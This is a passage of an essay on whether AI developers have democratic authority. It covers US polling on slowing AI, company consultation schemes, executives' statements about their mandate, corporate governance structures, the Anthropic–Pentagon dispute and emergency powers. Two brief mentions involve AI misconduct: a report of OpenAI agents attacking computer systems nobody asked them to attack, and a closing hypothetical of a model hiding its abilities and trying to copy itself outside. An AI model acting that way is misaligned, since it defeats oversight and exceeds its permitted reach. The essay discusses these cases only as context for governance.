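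State governors have meanwhile stopped some data centre construction. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reports that New York's Kathy Hochul announced a moratorium on large data centres in July 2026 and that Greg Abbott of Texas paused permits for them in September. Voters can dismiss these governors, but the governors were deciding whether data centres could be built in their states, not whether frontier AI should be developed. Abbott wanted an audit of the effects on the state's electricity grid and water supply, and a company that cannot build in Texas can train the same model elsewhere.

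### What the polls found

Pollsters, unlike legislators, have asked the public directly about the pace of AI and stopping it. Polls are not binding, so they cannot pass the fourth test, but they might show what the public would decide if it had the power.

Research organisations that do not campaign have mostly asked about the speed and regulation of AI. They include the AP-NORC Center, whose poll Labow reports, Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), Quinnipiac University (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The polling company Verasight (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*) and the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, each asked a different question about a pause. Two other groups with policy aims, Demand Progress (2025) and the think tank AI Policy Institute (*The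 AI Safety Majority*, 2026), made people choose between alternatives.

| Poll | When | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too quickly 64%, about right roughly 25%, too slowly 8% |
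| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | US adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | No 74%, yes 13% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Has the government done too much or too little to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger? | Favour 67%, oppose 16%, not sure 17% |
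| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Support 64% |
| Demand Progress | October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | More government oversight with slower progress, or less oversight with faster progress? | More oversight 54%, faster progress 23%, unsure 23% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17%, not sure 20% |
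| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | Standards 66%, ban 21%, not sure 13% |

A Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites found 57% of Americans in favour of immediate federal regulation and 63% in favour of a pause, which Austin describes as covering both AI development and the construction of data centres. Austin does not give the sample or the exact question. If the Journal asked about both at once, someone who only opposed a data centre near their home could have said yes.

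The samples differ in quality. The AI Policy Institute recruited volunteers from online panels, while AP-NORC used a panel recruited by random selection, and Pew Research Center surveyed members of its own standing panel. Respondents in both the better samples and the campaigners' samples agree that AI is moving too fast and that the government does too little, so Americans in general probably think so too, but it is less certain that they support a pause.

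### How the question changes the answer

In AI Policy Institute polling, 63% of voters supported a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% supported the same ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. These results are consistent, because most voters ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But a campaigner or lobbyist who publishes only one of the results can say that the public wants a ban or that it doesn't, depending on which one they choose.

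In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, but only 21% chose the ban, which is a similar policy. The ban is broader, since it would cover any AI more powerful than today's systems, even if it fell short of human intelligence. But people also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative.

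Results vary even among polls that mention a trade-off. On the Demand Progress question, which set government oversight against speed, 54% favored oversight. A digest by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% would accept slower development for independent safety standards. The word "safety" seems to attract people whom the word "government" puts off, though the polls also differed in how easily people could say they were unsure.

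Even when a Fox News poll offered staying ahead of countries like China as a reason for rapid progress on AI, only two in ten registered voters chose it, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Trump's most loyal supporters are more willing to let companies continue. Nearly 55% of them want development to go on while Congress works on regulation, and 27% favour a pause, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Americans as a whole seem to want to slow AI development but not stop it, as CBS News put it in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September 2026 poll.

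Few Americans care enough about AI to base their vote on it. In Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than twice the share in the previous December but far behind the cost of living. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues.

This helps explain how a majority can want something for years without getting it. If 64% of people think AI is moving too fast and 16% of them treat AI as a priority, about 10% of the electorate (0.64 × 0.16) holds the majority view and might vote on it. Even those voters can punish a party only if a rival offers a different policy.

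Low salience weakens the polls as evidence of settled opinion, because people change views they hold lightly. But it doesn't show that people have agreed to let someone else decide. Hardly anyone would list lift safety among the country's top problems, but that doesn't give lift manufacturers permission to skip inspections.

### Who the public wants in charge

Polls that ask who should decide how AI develops do not favour the companies. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine the development of superhuman AI, their top choice was international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators, independent scientific bodies and then AI companies. The voters in Gold's report, both Democrats and Republicans, thought the American public should decide rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. However, a new group launched by Alex Bores, a politician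 whom the AI industry had made a top target in his failed run for Congress, sponsored that poll. Few voters of any party would side with billionaires in a question worded that way.

This agreement doesn't extend to who should do the regulating, on which the Fox News poll of December 2025 found no consensus. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from May 2026 in which 77% called federal regulation extremely or very urgent, but respondents split 51–49 over coordinating it with other countries. So no particular body can claim a mandate from these polls to take over. The polls do undermine the argument that the public has approved of the companies' work by not complaining, since between half and two-thirds of people say AI is moving too fast when pollsters ask.

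The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and makes "strong public buy-in" a condition of lifting it. It does not specify which public, how large a majority, or who would count. A poll could not establish buy-in, because the pollster's choice of alternatives might decide the result. Nor could signatures, because the people who sign already agree. The condition makes sense only with a process that passes the four tests, and the Statement's supporters would have to design one before anyone could say whether the ban should end.

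### What companies ask the public

Some AI companies have tried to consult the public themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the results slightly and trained a research model on them. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released.

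In 2023, OpenAI's "democratic inputs to AI" programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design experimental ways for people to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. Meta has run "community forums", and Google DeepMind had a similar project called STELA.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging such efforts, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 it chooses a question, asks the public and decides what to do with the answer. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision, which stands unless the company vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. At level 3 the company gives up the veto. At level 4 it commits to holding binding processes whenever some condition arises, such as a plan to deploy a new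 model. At level 5 public bodies also control when and how those processes take place.

The scale mainly measures how far the participants' answer binds the company. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, for instance whether the participants represent the population and understand the subject. They warn against moving up the scale quickly with a poor process, because the company could end up bound by a bad decision. By their account, Anthropic's exercise is arguably at level 1. Its participants represented the population well for a company experiment, but Anthropic set the question and could ignore the answer.

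A process can reach a high level without covering the most important decisions. A company could give the public complete control over how its chatbot talks about elections, which would be level 5 within that domain, and still make every decision about how powerful the next model should be. This is the journalist Lovely's main complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He says companies ask people how they would adjust the machine, "not whether it should exist at all". He argues that any legitimate democratic process for a technology this important would start with whether to build it. Amodei says he wants democratic processes to govern AI, but Lovely is unimpressed and endorses a description of the consultations as dressed-up "market research".

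The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a reason why better consultation would not answer this complaint. He holds that power over people needs to be justified in its purpose, in how it is exercised, and in who holds it. Having a thousand Americans correct a draft can improve a chatbot's rules and make the drafting fairer, but it does not establish what authorises these companies, rather than someone else or nobody, to build the system and write its rules.

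The companies have a partial answer. If one of them asked the public whether to go on and stopped after a no, its rivals would carry on. Only governments can put the question to the whole industry, and a company that profits from a yes would be a bad choice to run the vote. But this does not excuse keeping the question off the agenda altogether. A company could give the public a say over whether it releases a particular model, which Ovadya and colleagues use as an example of level 2. It could also promise to stop if a fair public process told all developers to stop.

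Lovely also says of the attempt to replace human labour that "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." The first half is true, but the second claims more than the polls show. Only 5% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted advanced AI as quickly as possible, but 73% supported slow and heavily regulated development. Voters might well approve a version of the project with strict conditions, though nobody has offered them one.

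### Whether a mandate is needed at all

One objection to requiring a democratic mandate is that nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet. Inventors built them, people bought them, and legislatures intervened when something went wrong. If each had needed public approval first, some might have come much later or not at all, and the public would have been worse off.

The history is less uniform than that. Austrians voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, and Swedes and Italians have also held referendums on nuclear power. Regulators in most rich countries decide whether a new drug may go on sale, and the public seems to want the same for AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a light-touch approach by 68% to 20%. Societies let most inventions through without prior approval, but they have tended to require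 it when a mistake could kill many people who had no part in it, and the AI companies' own staff say AI carries that risk.

A more basic objection is that people in free countries do not need a mandate to do what the law allows. If a scientist needed majority approval for her research, it could be stopped by popular prejudice. The AI companies are lawfully incorporated, they answer to courts for the harm they cause, and customers pay for their products, though whether buying a subscription amounts to consent is a separate question. On this view, the people who want to stop the companies need a mandate, and they do not have one either. They do lack one, since the polls provide no mandate for either superintelligence or a ban.

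But the general permission comes from legislatures, which left people free to build things because most things can't hurt everyone at once. Congress never considered whether that permission should cover a machine that might kill everyone. A liberal can consistently want nearly all research to be free but think that the few projects able to end everyone's freedom need approval first. The dispute is then about which projects those are, and the argument from general liberty doesn't settle it.

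The remaining objection is that the public would choose badly because AI is hard to understand. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* did find a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. But if ignorance explained the public's caution, heavy users should be much less cautious than people who never use AI. The difference in Annenberg's survey was small: 63% of heavy users said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users.

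Differences by age support the objection better. Bostrom's argument implies that old people should generally want superintelligence soonest, because they have the least time to wait for its cures. Yet the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Older voters may have overlooked what they stand to gain, but they may just as easily have heard of the possible cures and not believed in them, or care more about their grandchildren's safety than about living longer. A poll can't distinguish these explanations, but a citizens' assembly might if its members spent several weekends with experts and Bostrom's figures.

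Even an informed public can be too cautious. After the vote on Zwentendorf, Austria built a coal-fired power station a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so the voters may well have made a mistake that cost lives. Engineers who thought so could campaign for another vote, but being right would not have entitled them to start the reactor.

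## What AI company leaders say about their own authority

The heads of the leading AI companies need hardly anyone's permission to build a more capable system, unlike the engineers at Zwentendorf, who could not start their reactor after the vote. Journalists often ask these leaders what gives them the right. Some answer that they have no such right. Others say that they are the most competent people for the job, that they hold the technology in trust for humanity, or that somebody worse would build it if they stopped. Most have given more than one of these answers.

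### "No one. Honestly, no one"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has disclaimed authority most plainly. In a November 2025 CBS interview on *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026). He added that he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. The clip circulated again in November 2026.

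In September 2026 Amodei went further and told CBS that he was uneasy about private companies building AI at all, as Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*. When the interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments," and explained that a single government could abuse AI just as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about handing anything over, but suggested joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years".

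Amodei's worry about a single government is reasonable, but until the right combination of governments exists as a body, he is the one judging which governments belong in it. Lovely also points out that Amodei thinks very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so the oversight might start after the decisions it was meant to govern.

In October 2016 Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. The closest it came was a 2023 programme of grants for democratic experiments, whose results it did not have to follow. In August 2026 Altman was still worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and nobody else would have a say, as SiliconANGLE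 reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that lawmakers often told him Facebook had too much power over speech, and that he agreed. His company then set up an outside Oversight Board, which can overturn its decisions to remove or keep particular posts. The board's advice on general policy does not bind the company, and the board has no say over what AI the company builds.

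### Trusting the builders' judgement

Hardly any executives argue openly that their skill gives them a right to decide for everyone. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came closest in 2023, when he said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and that nobody in government could get the rules right. More often, leaders ask people to trust their judgement. "Take our word for it," Altman told Axios (2026) in September, about the much more capable models that OpenAI had coming. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft promised in December 2025 that his company would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Amodei makes the same promise about Anthropic. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

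These promises are worth having, and the people who make them know more than most about when a system is becoming dangerous. But each promise lets the company decide when its condition for stopping has been met, and some of these decisions are not technical. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that AI's benefits make it worth putting up with "some bad things happening", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee against hacks, scams and misuse, because he thinks people will do far more good than harm with AI. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, adds that he ruled out "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

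Societies accept bargains like this for cars and aeroplanes, so the opinion is not outrageous. But knowing how to train a model does not help anyone decide how many pensioners should lose their savings to scammers so that other people can have better medicine. That depends on how to weigh one person's losses against another's gains, and Altman has no more standing to settle it than the pensioners do. He also decides which harms the world should accept, and an outsider who disagrees can only complain.

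### Holding AI in trust

OpenAI's 2018 charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another's interest, such as a trustee managing a child's inheritance. Anthropic has a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, recommended a shared international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a body of many countries to oversee both. He and his co-founders had spent years trying to win DeepMind independent legal status inside Google. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google ended those talks in 2021.

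Other leaders reject the idea of a trustee. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and criticised rivals who wanted to direct it centrally. Altman told Politico that he understood why some people wanted a single laboratory to hold dangerous AI and share out the gains, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He has a point, because people who receive a share of the gains may still have no say in what the laboratory does, although selling everyone access doesn't give them a say in how the next system is built either.

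Normally, whoever owns the property appoints the trustee, and the beneficiaries can take a bad trustee to court. Humanity appointed neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and a herder in Mongolia cannot sue under OpenAI's charter. English law calls someone who starts managing trust property without an appointment a trustee *de son tort*, roughly "by his own wrong", and courts hold him to a trustee's duties. It is probably fairest to treat an executive who says he is looking after AI for humanity the same way. He has taken on duties to account for what he does and to put the beneficiaries first, but announcing that he is doing the job does not give him a right to it.

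### Somebody worse

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. Amodei left OpenAI over differences about safety and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each founder could sincerely believe that the existing laboratories were not safe enough, and might have been right, but each new company also gave the others another competitor.

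The rival that AI company leaders fear is now usually China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes passages in which he also warns of governments and corporations using AI for propaganda and of swarms of armed drones. Any holder of such power could pose these dangers, including his own government, as he acknowledged to CBS.

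The argument from necessity holds that a company may build a dangerous machine because a worse company would otherwise build it first. It has some factual support, since American laboratories are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones, but a Chinese developer who distrusts the United States can make the same argument. It also justifies less than the companies using it need, because a company can rely on an emergency only while it lasts, like Feinberg's hiker, who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard. Even if the argument succeeds, the company should hand over control once someone with a better claim can take it.

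Musk has been franker about wanting control for himself. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he was not comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had "strong influence" over it. At xAI's launch of Grok 4 that July, he said that AI would probably turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. That remark does not justify his authority or address the concerns of people who would rather not live through a bad outcome.

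### What Amodei's two essays hand over

Any leader can say that others should help decide, so a better test of such disclaimers is whether he gives someone else the power to refuse him, and whether he can later take that power back. Amodei's two essays on "pacing the frontier" contain the most detailed offer any of these executives has made.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

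Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would allow time for public deliberation.

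The political scientist Dave Karpf replied within the week in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Karpf's main objection is to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can impose severe fines.

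Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for $80,000 will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the company's funders pay evaluators as much as its employees, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while the energy company hid its losses.

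Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, answers part of this criticism. It sets out five principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has started doing voluntarily. Parekh compares the two in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) and a sequel, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

| Decision | What Anthropic does by its own choice | What Amodei wants the law to require |
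|---|---|---|
| Letting outsiders inspect | Has evaluators working inside the company | Evaluators inside every frontier company, on the model of bank supervisors |
| Using a new model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days | A longer wait, of 60 to 90 days |
| Training a more capable model | Has postponed its next main training run from November to January at the earliest | An agency could block the run if safeguards have not kept up |
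| Releasing a model | Has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Government testers, or private ones with a licence, could block the release |

Under the voluntary steps, outsiders get information but no power to refuse. Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait he wants the law to require. The legislation he wants would let a public agency stop Anthropic from training a model even if he thought the model was safe. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

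Karpf had complained that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic. That is partly true of rules that would make rivals copy what Anthropic already does. It is less true of a power to block training, which might be used on Anthropic first because it is among the leaders. The postponed training run also sets Anthropic back against its rivals, since Amodei says American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not seem very worried about the delay, although share prices move for many reasons.

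Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposed agency would decide how fast companies build and with what safeguards. It could block any model until it was safe enough, but its job would not include asking whether people want superintelligence. Anyone who thinks the public should answer that question first, as Lovely does, would still consider the proposal inadequate. But it could be acceptable to people who mainly want a public body able to say no to a company, provided that Congress passed it.

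A few hours after the second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as developers proved their safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as a standard for laboratories to agree on. Parekh notes that the proposal gives no role to government and has no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a shared standard would let outsiders see when a company had broken it, though they could do nothing about the breach.

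OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. That same month, Altman told Fortune that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast the company moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Safety may have required the pause, but the company decided on it alone, and the public learned of it about two months later.

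### Leaving decisions to machines

On 18 November 2026, Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed that giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea", as EconoTimes reported in *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He thought that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design.

A week later, Axios reported that executives at other companies were objecting to a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Lovely adds that a lawsuit had revealed an old Anthropic slide about its product vision, which described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

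Amodei denied that he held this view and called the suggestion absurd. Like Altman, he called government by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. He argued that the case against autocrats applies equally to machines, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He supports using AI to drive cars, design medicines and write software, which he distinguished from government by AI.

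His denial covers only his own stated beliefs, and the report was about what his employees believe. The executives who criticised them work for competitors and had something to gain from the story. An old slide is weak evidence of anyone's present plans, and its author may have been joking. On the public record, the leaders of both companies reject rule by AI, and some people at Anthropic reportedly expect it or would welcome it in certain circumstances.

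The distinction between automating tasks and governing is harder to apply than Amodei suggests. Suppose a health minister asks an AI system which medicines the state should pay for. At first she reads its reasons and sometimes overrules it. After five years of it nearly always being right, she signs whatever it recommends, because she cannot follow the analysis and would look foolish if she refused and patients died. She never gave up any authority and the system only did a task, yet it now decides who gets treatment. Amodei's principle would require her to keep a real ability to refuse, even when that makes the health service less efficient. A company that sells the system earns more when she relies on it, so his principle may conflict with his business interests.

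### Who can overrule the chief executive

Corporate structure is better evidence of who holds authority than interviews are. Anthropic described its structure when it filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune reported the terms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. Because a board can dismiss a chief executive, the trustees could in effect remove Amodei by electing directors who would dismiss him.

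On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders, including Amodei, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders keep this control unless the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their share of Anthropic's wealth, which they can do without losing any of this voting power.

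The trust is a real check on investors, because trustees who own no stock have less reason to favour profit over the company's mission. It protects the public from the company less well, because the trustees do not represent anyone outside the company. The public did not elect them and cannot dismiss them. The trust's powers have no end date, but shareholders and directors can amend them through the procedures in the company's rules.

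OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares and the sole right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, let the change go ahead with conditions. On safety and security, the directors must put the company's mission before shareholders' interests, and a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

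The attorneys general of California and Delaware are both elected, so OpenAI's structure gives officials with a public mandate some power over the company, which Anthropic's does not. But the two states have about 40 million people, or 0.5% of humanity, and their attorneys general can enforce charity law but cannot decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

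In June 2023 Altman told an audience that nobody should trust one person with AI and that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did fire him that November, but its formal power was not enough to keep him out. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors campaigned for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The employees could force the board to reverse its decision because the company could not run without them, an advantage they will lose if AI takes over their work.

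At Meta the question hardly arises. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so nobody can dismiss him against his will.

### When a company refuses a government

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over whether a company may limit how an elected government uses its AI. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the company's usage policy applied to the work. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his officials to seek contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

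Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. The day before, Amodei wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, and he opposed the label for Anthropic.

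The government's case starts from Amodei's admission that nobody elected him. Voters chose the president, the president chose the defense secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both. On this view, once officers depend on a system, its supplier should not be able to interrupt an operation because the company disapproves. Allowing this would also set a precedent for companies with worse motives, such as one that refused to let tax inspectors use its software on billionaires. Altman agreed with the general principle and said he was surprised by how many people would rather give power to unelected companies than to an elected government.

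Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell something is different from ruling. When Pfizer barred the use of its drugs in executions in 2016, it did not claim a right to govern the states that wanted them. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also argued that "any lawful use" was a poor safeguard because the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a file on every citizen. He also thought the models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone.

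Simmons distinguishes a state from a business. A business has no right to have anyone as a client, and it does not owe everyone its services. A state can impose duties, but a democratic state does so by law. Hegseth was asking for a contract, and Congress had passed no statute requiring Anthropic to supply AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic was therefore entitled to refuse, and the government to buy from someone else. Punishing the company for its refusal is much harder to defend. If Congress did pass such a law, Amodei could challenge it in court or resign rather than obey it, but he could no longer say he was merely declining an offer.

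The defence also depends on other suppliers being available. The department had a replacement within hours, so Anthropic's refusal kept the company out of certain work but didn't determine whether the work would happen. If a company had the only superintelligence, its refusal would determine the country's defence policy, and its consent might too. A right to refuse that is harmless in a competitive market could then become a veto over the government.

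Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court was deciding what limits the military should observe. Relations had improved enough by the end of September for Trump to include Amodei among the executives he summoned to the White House to sign the voluntary accord on AI.

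### Disclaiming power while using it

Amodei is not clearly a hypocrite for saying that nobody elected him while he continues to run his company. A hypocrite fails to do what he says people ought to do, and it is not obvious what Amodei ought to do. He can disapprove of his position without being able to abolish it alone. If he resigned, the board would appoint a successor with the same power and no better mandate. If he closed the company, its rivals would have more power.

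He can, however, try to get others to change it, which is a fairer test. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation against rival groups backed by OpenAI's investors. When a senator expressed alarm at one of Anthropic's warnings, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that the people behind it were manipulating him and wanted "regulatory capture", in which companies use rules to shut out competitors. LeCun thought they wanted to regulate freely available models out of existence. Both descriptions could be true, because a company can want sensible rules and also want rules that suit it. Legislators can adopt the power to block training and leave out anything that only protects Anthropic, without having to work out which motive is stronger.

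Altman is more vulnerable to the charge. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before companies released their models would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind. But throughout, he said that people should control the future, and he has yet to support a public body that could make OpenAI stop.

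Candour has some value, because once a chief executive admits that nobody gave him this authority, his company can no longer easily claim that the public approved by subscribing. But the admission requires little of him. In *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argues that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. An honest executive can distract people in this way too, and a legislature that finds him reassuring may do nothing.

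The admission is most useful as a reason for regulation. Legislators sometimes leave a decision to private judgement because they trust the person making it, but here that person has told them he should not be deciding alone. Companies also do not need to wait for Congress. OpenAI accepted conditions from two attorneys general, which shows that a company can make binding commitments to public officials. Anthropic could offer California a contract that made its 14-day wait binding, gave state officials the right to inspect its records, and set a heavy penalty for breaking the terms.

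## Emergency powers in an acute AI crisis

Anthropic and California would need months to negotiate a contract like that, and in a crisis they might not have that long. Suppose evaluators inside an AI company find that a model in training has hidden some of its abilities and tried to copy itself to outside computers. Two rivals are a few weeks behind with similar designs. The president wants every large training run in the country to stop that day, and Congress has never voted on such a halt.

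An emergency power is temporary legal authority for an official to do what they normally may not, granted because the normal procedure would be too slow. It would let a public official order the halt, which is better than a company attacking its rivals on its own judgement. But the official might keep the power after the danger has passed, or use it for something else.

### The dictator and the sovereign

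The Roman Republic dealt with crises by appointing dictators. According to *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), the Senate could propose that the two consuls, who normally governed, appoint one. Neither consul could choose himself, so both had good reason to resist unless the need was real. The dictator served for at most six months, depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom stayed past his term. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, writes that the Senate could renew the term, but the strict six-month limit is the usual account.

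Machiavelli thought it essential that a dictator could do whatever the emergency required but could not change the constitution, for instance by taking powers from the Senate or the people. The classic safeguards are that someone other than the dictator declares the emergency, the purpose is fixed, the term is short and the constitution stays unchanged. Sulla broke them in 82 BC, when he became dictator with no time limit and a commission to rewrite the laws.

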